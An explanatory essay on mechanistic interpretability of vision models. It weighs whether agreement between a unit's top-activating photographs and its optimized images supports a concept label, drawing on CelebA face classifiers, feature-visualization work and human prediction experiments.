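# Agreement Between Real and Optimized Images as Evidence for What a Neuron Represents in a Vision Model

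## Background: units, real images and optimized images

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a prediction, such as the name of an object or whether a face looks young. It computes the prediction through many layers of simple calculations, and training determines what each calculation detects. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. In one of its older methods, researchers find images that produce a high output from a single part, then name the part after what those images share.

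The method has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes two ways to find such preferred stimuli for a part of an artificial network: searching a collection of photographs, and building an image from scratch by optimization. If the photographs and the optimized images both show eyeglasses, for example, researchers often take this agreement between real and optimized images as evidence that the part represents eyeglasses, and "eyeglasses" becomes its concept label. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how each set of images is produced.

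### Units and activations

Researchers usually call the part of the network under study a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns the network's input into a single number, the unit's activation, written a(x) for an image x. A single neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer and a feature of a sparse autoencoder all fit this definition. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary model that breaks a layer's activity into separate components. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons because one neuron can encode several concepts at once.

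A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records a response at every position, so a channel outputs a grid of numbers, its activation map. To rank images by a channel's response, a researcher must first reduce each grid to one number. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) describes the options. The maximum gives the peak strength of the feature, but one tiny patch that excites the filter can dominate it. The mean gives the amount of the feature across the image, but an intense spot and a faint response everywhere can produce the same mean. Using the standard deviation along with the mean distinguishes those two cases.

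The choice between maximum and mean as the reduction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a channel has a 7 × 7 map. Photograph A produces a response of 10 at one position and 0 at the other 48, while photograph B produces 2 everywhere. A ranks first by the maximum, 10 to 2, but B ranks first by the mean, 2 to about 0.2. Real and optimized images of a channel are therefore comparable only if both were obtained with the same reduction. Otherwise they belong to two different units under Oikarinen and colleagues' definition.

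Activations also lack a common scale across units. One unit may range from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, as Bäuerle and colleagues point out, so a value of 0.9 can be extreme for the first but low for the second.

### Top real images

Searching a dataset is the simpler method. The researcher runs every image through the model, records a(x) for each, and keeps the k images with the highest values, where k is commonly nine. These are the unit's top real images.

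The real images that rank highest for a unit are photographs, so the search cannot have created what they show. A researcher can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately or weakly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, consider this a big advantage over optimization, which generally yields one extreme example.

Photographs contain many things at once, so it can be hard to tell which of them activates a unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* makes the same point with a dog and a tennis ball. A larger k does not always resolve the ambiguity, since the images may share several things or differ in many respects. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) gives the many differences between images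 as a reason to generate images instead.

A dataset also contains only what people happened to photograph, and the nine images that activate a unit most may show just one of the several things it responds to. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit in CaffeNet, an early image classifier, that responded to the faces of lions as well as people. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, the images that pass a threshold cluster just above it, so moving the threshold slightly changes which images count as evidence.

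### Optimized images

Activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, works like training turned around. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, and takes a step in the direction that raises it:

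xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Here ε is the step size. The loop ends when the activation reaches a target or after a set number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps. The activation has many separate peaks as a function of the image, so the loop finds one of them, which may not be the highest.

Climbing a(x) alone produces what Nguyen and colleagues call "rubbish". In their example, the finished image strongly activates CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to a mismatch of frequencies. Natural photographs consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness and colour, whereas the gradient often has large high-frequency components, which are rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Olah and colleagues suspect that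 layers which skip or pool positions create part of this high-frequency pattern, though they say they do not fully understand it. Starting from a photograph instead of noise does not solve the problem, because the result can be an adversarial example, such as a barely changed picture of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich".

The remedy is a penalty R(x) that grows as the image looks less natural. The search now looks for

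x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where λ sets how much activation to give up for naturalness. At λ = 0 the noise returns. At a very large λ the image looks natural but has little to do with the unit.

The two methods would produce different results even if both worked perfectly. Let p(x) be the probability density of natural images, and let R(x) be −log p(x), so that improbable images are penalized more. Then x* is the highest point of a distribution proportional to p(x)·exp(a(x)/λ), which is the density of natural images tilted towards high activation. Ranking a dataset approximates p(x) with all images below an activation cutoff removed. Zhou and colleagues draw this contrast and propose sampling from the tilted distribution, which gives a varied set of images instead of a single peak. The peak need not resemble the top-ranked images, which is part of why people find agreement between them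 persuasive.

An image can activate a unit strongly without activating it selectively. An image that maximizes the "hartebeest" output of a classifier is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore favour maximizing a unit's share of the activation across its layer, which they compute with the softmax function. For output units, Zhu and Cangelosi reject this and maximize the raw score, since a unit's share can rise just because the competing outputs fall.

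### Kinds of image prior

Any constraint that keeps optimized images natural-looking is an image prior. There are four main kinds:

- Smoothness penalties charge the search for differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image slightly at every step.
- Frequency constraints make the search adjust the waves that add up to an image instead of its pixels. One version, MACO, holds the strength of each wave at the level typical of natural photographs and lets only its alignment vary.
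- Generative networks turn a short code into a realistic image, and the search adjusts the code, so every candidate is something the generator can draw.
- Diffusion models turn noise into an image in many small steps, usually under the guidance of a text prompt, and the search adjusts the starting noise, the guidance or the prompt.

Researchers often combine the simpler priors with small random shifts, rotations and rescalings between optimization steps, to remove patterns that activate the unit only at one exact position.

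Olah and colleagues place all such constraints on a spectrum that runs from no constraint, which produces adversarial examples, to searching a dataset for real images. The stronger the constraint, the more an optimized image resembles a photograph retrieved from the dataset, and the less surprising it is when the two agree. A strong generator can also add content of its own.

Most recent work sits at the strong end. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) write that activation maximization had made limited progress in recent years, partly because its images were hard to interpret, and they set out to revive it with diffusion. Their method searches for prompt words that make the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that activate the chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that relying on text limits the pictures to properties a prompt can express. *DiG-IN* avoids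 this limit by adjusting the starting noise and the numerical guidance directly.

To choose a starting prompt, Augustin and colleagues have another model list the objects in the unit's most activating training images. They then generate pictures of each object and start from the object whose pictures activate the unit most on average. The optimized image therefore depends partly on the top real images. If both show water, their agreement is weaker evidence that the unit represents water than it would be if the search had started from noise.

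### CelebA and a running example

Faces make a convenient test case because a large dataset with named attributes exists. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. A professional labeling company labeled each image for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including Eyeglasses, Bald and Young.

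Those labels vary in quality. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed on Eyeglasses for 3 images, on Bald for 18 and on Young for 169. The team then audited the original labels for the attributes on which people mostly agreed. By the auditors' consensus, the label was wrong for 43.4% of 500 images labeled "bald", compared with 3.0% for "eyeglasses". The audit excluded Young because the annotators had disagreed about it too often. CelebA's labels therefore support claims about eyeglasses better than claims about baldness, and support both better than claims about who counts as young.

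Suppose a face classifier is trained on CelebA to predict Young. For one unit in a late layer, the top real images all show people in eyeglasses, and so does the optimized image. For a second unit, both kinds of image show bald heads. Since glasses and baldness are more common among older people, it would be easy to conclude that the model has learned to detect them and lowers its "young" score when it finds them.

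The classifier is hypothetical, but the ingredients are real. Liu and colleagues averaged the faces that gave a hidden neuron high, medium and low responses, and found that people could easily name what changed from one average to the next, such as gender or race. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, produced optimized images for channels of a CelebA classifier with StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. Their search maximizes

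F(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖²

where w is the generator's code, G(w) the face it draws, F the mean activation of the channel, and ŵ the centre of the generator's space of codes. The search starts at ŵ, in effect an average face, and the penalty charges it for moving away. Most of the results pass for real people. At small values of λ they turn into something like caricatures, with exaggerated features.

### Three claims in one label

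To call the first unit "the eyeglasses unit" is to run together three claims:

- The unit responds to images with the concept. Faces with eyeglasses tend to give it higher activations than faces without.
- The unit responds because of the concept. If someone removes the glasses from a face and leaves the rest of the picture alone, the activation drops.
- The model uses the unit to decide. If someone changes the unit's activation, the "young" score changes.

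The claim about response is only correlational, and nine photographs can't establish even that. They show that the unit's highest activations occur on images with glasses, but not whether most faces with glasses activate the unit at all.

A unit's activation can correlate with glasses even if glasses don't cause it. Suppose the people in CelebA who wear glasses are mostly older men. A unit that responds to lined skin around the eyes would then activate strongly on many photographs of people wearing glasses, and removing the glasses would not change its activation. The optimized image is supposed to help here, because the search should add glasses only if they raise the activation or the prior favours them.

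Top real images and optimized images don't show whether the network uses a unit in its decisions. Oikarinen and colleagues divide a network at the unit's layer and distinguish input-based explanations, which describe how the image determines the activation, from output-based explanations, which describe how the activation, together with the rest of the layer, determines the prediction. Both sets of images depend only on the part of the network up to the unit's layer. A researcher could replace every weight after that layer so that the "young" score ignored the unit, and both sets would stay the same. Testing whether the unit affects decisions requires intervening on it, for example by ablation, which means setting its activation to zero or another fixed value and measuring how the output changes.

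## The case that agreement supports a concept label

On the most favourable view, agreement between real and optimized images is strong evidence that a unit responds to images of a concept because of the concept itself. Photographs mislead when something other than the obvious subject raises the activation, and optimized images do so when the search finds noise or stops at an unrepresentative peak. Since these errors have different causes, they should seldom lead to the same wrong concept. If both sets of images show eyeglasses, the simplest explanation is that eyeglasses activate the unit.

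If a unit responds to lined skin around the eyes, the photographs that activate it most may show glasses, but an image optimized from noise should show lined skin, and the researcher would notice the mismatch. The researcher would accept the wrong label, "glasses", only if the optimized image also showed glasses for an unrelated reason.

### Triangulation in other sciences

Epidemiologists call this kind of reasoning triangulation. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as combining approaches whose main biases are largely unrelated. A study that observes people's habits may mistake the effects of income for those of the habit. One that compares people by their genetic variants is much less open to that error, but differences in ancestry can bias it. If both find the same effect, neither income nor ancestry readily explains the match.

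Lawlor and colleagues require that the approaches address the same question. For a unit, this means reducing its activation map to one number in the same way. The researcher must also state the main biases of each approach and, where possible, their direction. Ideally, the two approaches have opposite biases, and real and optimized images come fairly close to this. A photograph is full of context, which encourages the viewer to name a whole object or scene, while an image optimized from noise has little context and may look like just a texture.

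Lawlor and colleagues do not count running several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation, because the same unmeasured factor can bias all of them. *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that faulty data, such as misclassified outcomes, can bias different methods in the same direction. A similar problem can arise for units when the optimized image depends on the photographs, or on a generator trained on similar ones.

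A match also supports a label only if it could have failed. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) describes the philosopher Staley's requirement of discriminant validation, under which different sources of evidence should not converge when the phenomenon is absent. A researcher could apply it by examining units that do not respond to glasses. If the photographs and optimized images for those units often showed glasses anyway, a match on glasses would be weak evidence that a unit represents them.

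### Faces in a network trained without labels

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) made an early version of the argument in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabeled images. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video.

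They then tested every neuron on 37,000 new images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of other objects. For each neuron they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from objects. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". In the same network before training, the best neuron reached 67.0%. When they removed the frames in which software detected a face and retrained the network, the best neuron reached only 72.5%.

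To check that the neuron's ideal stimulus really was a face, Le and colleagues used both methods. They collected the 48 test images with the highest activations, and they searched for

x* = argmaxₓ f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

where f(x) is the neuron's output and ‖x‖ is the overall intensity of the image. (The published formula has "arg min", but the text describes a maximum.) Both the photographs and the optimized image showed faces, and the team concluded that the neuron had learned the concept.

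They also said they wanted both kinds of image because each can mislead. The most activating photographs can reflect noise, since a few may rank high by accident, and optimization can stop at a peak that is not the highest. An accident in the ranking has no obvious way to affect where the optimization stops.

The optimized image is stronger evidence than the photographs. Its only constraint was a fixed overall intensity, which does not favor any particular content, so the face cannot have come from the constraint. The photographs are weaker evidence because Le and colleagues picked this neuron for separating faces from objects best on the same 37,000 images, which made faces likely among its top 48.

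### Separating causes from correlates

Le and colleagues used real and optimized images as checks on each other, in case either was misleading. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert make the stronger claim that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate" with the causes. A photograph contains everything in front of the camera, whereas optimization starting from noise should add only what raises the neuron's activation.

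Their examples come from one middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* sets the top photographs of four units beside their optimized images and asks which reading is right:

- baseballs, or stripes?
- animal faces, or snouts?
- clouds, or fluffiness?
- buildings, or sky?

In each pair, the photographs suggest the first reading and the optimized image suggests the second. These partial disagreements matter to the argument because the optimized image would add nothing if it always showed a baseball when the photographs did. Since it sometimes shows only stripes, an optimized image that shows the whole object is informative.

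Photographs can also help correct a label based on an optimized image. For another unit in the same layer, a single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The team then optimized several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the team changed the label to fur texture. They checked the new label against photographs, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur, and found it broadly correct.

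*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) contains the most explicit defence of agreement. Olah and colleagues discuss a unit in InceptionV1 that they believe detects dog heads from any angle. Its optimized image has an impossible geometry but plainly contains the parts of a dog's head, and the photographs that activate the unit most support the same reading. The combination, they write, is "already quite a strong argument". The optimized image establishes a causal link, while the photographs test what the unit responds to in practice and whether it also responds to something unrelated.

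Another InceptionV1 unit failed that last check. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its optimized images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues therefore concluded that the unit has several unrelated meanings. So comparing real and optimized images can lead a researcher to reject a single label as well as accept one.

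The same team lists seven arguments that certain units detect curves. The first two use optimized images and photographs. Others involve drawing artificial curves at many angles, rotating photographs until the unit stops responding, and setting weights by hand to rebuild the detector. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, bases its claim that curves cause the response on optimized images and on maps of which parts of an image excite the unit. It considers artificial curves the best evidence that the unit tolerates changes of colour, brightness and texture. So even strong supporters of agreement treat it as support for a label that further tests should refine.

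If glasses appear in an image optimized with a weak prior, adding them probably raised the unit's activation on that image. This does not show that glasses noticeably raise its activation on ordinary photographs. Real photographs provide the missing evidence, because they show glasses and high activation together in images that were not made to activate the unit.

Researchers still interpret optimized images this way. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a method that identifies the neurons contributing to a prediction, then uses MACO, the frequency constraint described earlier, to produce an image that maximizes the sum of their activations. The paper treats this image as a representation of the features those neurons encode.

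### A mismatch on faces

Song, Atalla and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to see people like people*, describe a case where the two methods did not agree. They used ratings of 2,222 photographs to build a model that predicts how attractive people find a face. The model's features came from VGG16, a network other researchers had trained to classify objects. They identified the nine units in a late layer that contributed most to the attractiveness score and looked at the nine photographs that activated each unit most.

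The photographs suggested that the nine units represented eyes, hair with bangs, high nose bridges and red lips. Images optimized for the same units from a random start showed no particular facial patterns. The researchers did not find this surprising, because the network had learned from objects in general.

Song and colleagues' photographs could only have shown faces, since the dataset contained nothing else. A researcher who looked only at the photographs might have called one unit an eye detector, and the optimized image would have given a reason to doubt that label. They got a better match when they started from a photograph of a face and optimized the model's final score. That image emphasized the eyes, nose, cheeks and outline of the face, in line with the photographs. But the starting photograph already contained all of these parts, so this match is much weaker evidence than one obtained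 by starting from noise. It also concerns the model's output rather than the nine units.

### Two optimized images of one face unit

The CelebA classifier of Szabó and colleagues is the closest published case to the running example. They started with an InceptionV1 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and continued its training on CelebA without freezing any layers. The network predicted the 40 attributes with a mean accuracy of 90%. The team then produced two optimized images apiece for channels in its top convolutional layer.

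The first came from Lucid, a software library based on the methods in *Feature Visualization*. Lucid adjusts the waves that add up to an image and has no model of faces. The second came from the StyleGAN2 search described earlier, which adjusts the latent code of a face generator. Both searches maximized the channel's mean activation.

The StyleGAN2 search includes a penalty, λ‖w − ŵ‖², that grows as the image moves away from the average face. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1 and adding glasses means moving a distance of 5 from the average. The penalty is then 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, so adding glasses improves the score only if it raises the channel's activation by more than 2.5. A distinctive feature in the result is therefore some evidence that the channel responds to it, or to something that changes along with it in the generator.

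For each channel, Lucid produced organic, face-like patterns and StyleGAN2 produced a realistic portrait. The two images often seemed to show the same nonexistent person, or at least shared unusual facial features. StyleGAN2 can only draw faces, so a face in both images is weak evidence of what the channel represents. A shared unusual feature is better evidence because Lucid used no generator, so the feature in its image could not have come from one.

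The comparison also showed that some features that appeared in the StyleGAN2 portraits across many runs were artifacts of the optimization. Szabó and colleagues give the person's apparent gender as an example. Repeated runs could not reveal this, because every run started from the same average face and differed only in the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds to fine detail. A bias in the starting point or the generator would affect all the runs alike. A second method with a different prior could reveal it, as the complementary-errors argument predicts.

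The team also repeated the StyleGAN2 search for one channel while reversing the sign of more and more of its largest weights, from none up to 39. Most of the changes made little difference to the portrait, but some changed it a great deal, and by the end the search could no longer move away from the average face. For this channel, at least, the portrait's distinctive features depended on the channel's weights and not on the generator alone.

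However, both images in this study are optimized, and the team did not compare them with the channel's top real images. The match suggests that the shared features do not come from one particular prior, but it does not show whether real faces with those features activate the channel. Szabó and colleagues also caution that people readily make up stories about ambiguous pictures, so they recommend following visual comparisons with quantitative tests.

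### Eyeglasses in a single unit

A quantitative test can start from a concept and look for units that encode it. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, took a network trained only to tell people apart and tested whether its units encoded the CelebA attributes. For each attribute, they ranked the units of every layer by how much they contributed to predicting it, then trained a simple classifier to detect the attribute from a single unit's activation. With the best unit for eyeglasses, the classifier was correct on 96.1% of the CelebA test images.

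Eyeglasses are rare in CelebA, which makes this figure look better than it is. According to *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023), only 6.46% of the training images have them, so a program that always answered "no glasses" would be right 93.54% of the time. Lingenfelter and Hand, in *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, criticize the use of accuracy on CelebA for this reason. Dataset Ninja's *CelebA Dataset* gives the counts needed to make the same comparison for the other two attributes on which a single unit passed 96%. The baselines below use the whole dataset, while the units' accuracies come from the test images.

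| Attribute | Always giving the commoner answer | Best single unit | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 58.3% | 96.2% | 91% |
| Eyeglasses | 93.5% | 96.1% | 40% |
| Wearing Hat | 95.2% | 96.3% | 24% |

The three accuracies are almost equal, but the unit for Male improves on its baseline by 38 percentage points and the unit for Eyeglasses by less than 3.

The eyeglasses result is still useful evidence. Diniz and Schwartz trained their classifiers on equal numbers of faces with and without the attribute, so the training data did not favour "no glasses". If the classifier is right on 96.1% of each group, then out of 1,000 CelebA faces it finds 63 of the roughly 65 with glasses and wrongly flags about 36 of the 935 without. In that case, the unit carries a lot of information about glasses, although more than a third of the faces it flags have none.

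This result supports the case for agreement indirectly. A single unit can track eyeglasses closely even in a network that nobody trained to detect them, so "eyeglasses unit" is a reasonable starting hypothesis. Such units may still be rare, since Diniz and Schwartz searched the whole network for the best one. Something other than the glasses themselves may also cause the activation.

Diniz and Schwartz also concluded that maximizing a unit can give a wrong picture of what it encodes. For each of eight eyeglasses units, they averaged the 100 faces that activated it most and the 100 that activated it least. Glasses did not always go with high activation. If a unit signals glasses by a low activation, its top photographs and its optimized image may both lack glasses, and a researcher who relied on agreement would miss that unit. This does not count against a label of "glasses" when the photographs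 and the optimized image both show them.

### How much a match should change a belief

How strongly agreement supports a label depends on whether the two kinds of image are independent, as an invented example shows. Before looking at any images, a researcher gives a 10% probability that a unit is an eyeglasses unit, meaning that glasses raise its activation. The other 90% covers the possibilities that the unit responds to something else, to several things, or to nothing a person could name. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes earlier labeling methods for using only highly activating images, which leaves the last possibility out of account.

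Let E be the hypothesis that this is an eyeglasses unit, R the finding that its top real images show glasses, and O the finding that its optimized image does. Bayes' rule gives

odds of E after both findings = odds of E before × P(R | E) / P(R | not E) × P(O | R, E) / P(O | R, not E)

Suppose the initial probability that a unit represents eyeglasses is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If an eyeglasses unit is three times as likely as any other unit to have glasses in its top real images, finding glasses there raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

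Now suppose that the optimized image shows glasses for 80% of eyeglasses units and 20% of other units, whatever the photographs show. In this independent case, an optimized image that shows glasses favours the hypothesis by 4 to 1. The odds become 12 to 9, so the probability rises from 25% to about 57%.

In the dependent case, the researcher sees the same two pictures of eyeglasses as before, but the optimized image mostly repeats what the photographs show. It still shows glasses for 80% of eyeglasses units, but it now also shows them for 70% of other units whose photographs happen to show glasses. The ratio is 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.14, so the probability that the unit is an eyeglasses unit rises only from 25% to about 28%.

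A mismatch is also stronger evidence when the methods are independent. If the photographs show glasses but the optimized image does not, the probability that the "glasses" label is correct falls to about 8% with independent methods and about 18% with dependent ones.

Even if the two kinds of image were fully independent evidence, there would still be a 43% chance that the label is wrong. For a 90% chance that it is right, together they would have to favour the hypothesis by 81 to 1, instead of 12 to 1. With a starting probability of 30%, the independent match would raise the probability to about 84%. The researcher could justify a higher starting probability by measuring how well the unit's activation separates faces with and without glasses, as Diniz and Schwartz did. But if that measurement used the same photographs as the ranking, the top real images would no longer count as separate evidence.

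## The case for relying on real images

On a more sceptical view, an optimized image adds little once a researcher has seen the photographs that activate a unit most. Those photographs already show what activates the unit on the kind of input the model will receive, while the optimized image may be hard to read or may activate the unit in a way that photographs do not. In the Bayes example, an independent optimized image raised the probability that the unit was an eyeglasses unit from 25% to 57%. If people often misread optimized images, they are about as likely to "see glasses" for other units as for eyeglasses units, and the probability stays close to 25%.

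Most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which people study example images for a unit and then predict how it will respond to new ones. Someone who has learned what the unit represents should predict well.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network rather than on its final decisions. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs from ImageNet, one that activated a given unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. Some trials also showed nine example images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least. These examples were either photographs or images optimized with the method from *Feature Visualization*.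 The other trials had no examples. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Borowski and colleagues showed ten people familiar with neural networks example images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Across 45 channels, participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized images and 92% when they were photographs. Without examples, they stayed near chance. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work better.

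A second experiment tested 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, on 80 channels. With nine high-activation and nine low-activation examples, participants scored 91% with photographs and 72% with optimized images. With a single high-activation example and no low-activation ones, they scored 73% and 64%. Experts did no better than laypeople. In the first experiment, results were only slightly better for channels hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret than for random ones.

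Optimized images carry information, but photographs help more with this task. The task suits photographs because the examples and the test pictures come from the same extreme end of the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that explanations are mainly meant to describe how units behave on natural images.

That answer is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but a concept label is also meant to explain why the unit responds. A participant who mistakes the lined-skin unit for an eyeglasses unit will pick the new face with glasses and usually be right, so the test cannot distinguish the two labels.

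### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test the claim in *Feature Visualization* that optimization separates causes from correlates. Someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when that cause disappears.

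Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and had to say which copy activated it more. Each copy had a 90-pixel-wide square covered in a uniform colour, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. For an eyeglasses unit, the square might hide the glasses in one copy and a piece of background in the other.

The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1, from nine layers and two types of branch. Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions:

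- With no example images, they were right 60% of the time.
- With nine optimized images, they were right about 67% of the time.
- With nine photographs, with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, or with five photographs and four optimized images together, they were right 66–67% of the time.

Only the condition without examples differed significantly from the rest. Optimized images therefore helped people understand causes neither better nor worse than photographs did, and the large advantage photographs had in the earlier task disappeared.

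Simple rules did almost as well as people who had seen examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied region. The two lead researchers, who had designed the test, beat the online workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Even the blurred photographs, which showed where the important patch was, did not help more than the other kinds of example. The test may be too hard to reveal a modest difference between kinds of image.

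A rough correction for guessing makes the results of the two tasks easier to compare. If a proportion k of people know the answer and the rest guess correctly half the time, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1.

| Task and examples | k with optimized images | k with real images |
|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, ten experts, nine high and nine low examples | 64% | 84% |
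| Two photographs, 23 people, nine high and nine low examples | 44% | 82% |
| Two photographs, 23 people, one high example | 28% | 46% |
| Covered copies, nine high examples | about 34% | 32–34% |

In the covered-copies task, k was already 20% without any examples. Seeing images of either kind raised it by only about 14 points.

The mixed condition is the closest these experiments came to testing agreement. People who saw both optimized images and photographs did no better than people who saw only photographs, which suggests that optimized images add little on average. But the optimized images replaced four of the nine photographs instead of being added to them. Zimmermann and colleagues also did not separate units whose two kinds of image matched from units whose images did not, so the result does not show whether a match identifies units with reliable labels.

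### More networks and harder comparisons

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units across nine networks. At least 63 people took part for each combination of network and kind of example, and 76,000 of their responses passed the quality checks.

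People answered correctly about 80% of the time on every network when the examples were photographs. They did worse with optimized images on all seven networks that had them. The other two networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and the usual method did not produce coherent images for them. One of the seven was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make its optimized images cleaner. People did better with these images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more.

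Weak optimization does not explain the gap, because the team adjusted the search for each unit until the optimized images activated that unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset did.

With photographs, people's confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones on almost every network. With optimized images, this held for two networks at most, so a person's confidence that an optimized image shows glasses is weak evidence that it does. How well people understood a unit from photographs correlated moderately with how well they understood it from optimized images on a few networks, but there was no general trend. If both methods revealed the same concept in the same units, these two measures of understanding should have correlated consistently.

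The study also found a weakness in photographs. In the standard task, the test photographs come from the extreme ends of the ranking. For two networks, the team instead drew them from around the 99th and 1st percentiles. Accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. In CelebA, a face at the 99th percentile still ranks above about 200,000 others. Nine top photographs may therefore describe a unit's most extreme responses well but its other responses much less well.

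### Replacing people with a similarity model

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the same task. In place of participants they used DreamSim, a model trained to judge how alike two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and a set of examples E. The probability that the program chooses correctly is

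p = σ(α[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

where q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ are the high and low examples, α is a scaling factor, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The program is likely to be right if the strong photograph looks like the high examples and the weak one looks like the low examples. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

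These scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that noise in the human data would impose on even a perfect predictor. In each of two networks, the team then used the scores to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. They later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the examples because people had done best with them.

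DreamSim's success weakens the case for using photographs as evidence for labels. It predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow, even though it compares how images look and forms no hypothesis about what the unit detects. People may also be solving the task by resemblance. A ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because its units responded to colour. A unit can therefore be predictable from its top photographs without representing anything that deserves a label such as "eyeglasses".

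### How much comes from ruling out the wrong answer

More recent work shows that people can do fairly well on this task while learning almost nothing from the high examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the task but replaced the photographs that activated a unit most with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000. These carry little information about the unit, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. It was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for a vision transformer (46 participants).

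This happens because a participant who sees that one test photograph resembles the low examples can reject it and choose the other without any idea of what the unit detects. How much this helps differs between networks, which can reverse comparisons between them. The 2023 study found the ResNet-50 easier to understand than the transformer, by 83% to 80%. Colin and colleagues measured each network from its own baseline and found a gain of 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer.

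Elimination could also have inflated the lead of photographs over optimized images, because low-activating photographs are probably easier to compare with a test photograph than low-activating optimized images. But it cannot account for the whole lead, since photographs still led by 9 points when Borowski and colleagues showed a single high example and no low ones. With nine high and nine low examples, the lead was 19 points, and some of the extra 10 may come from elimination.

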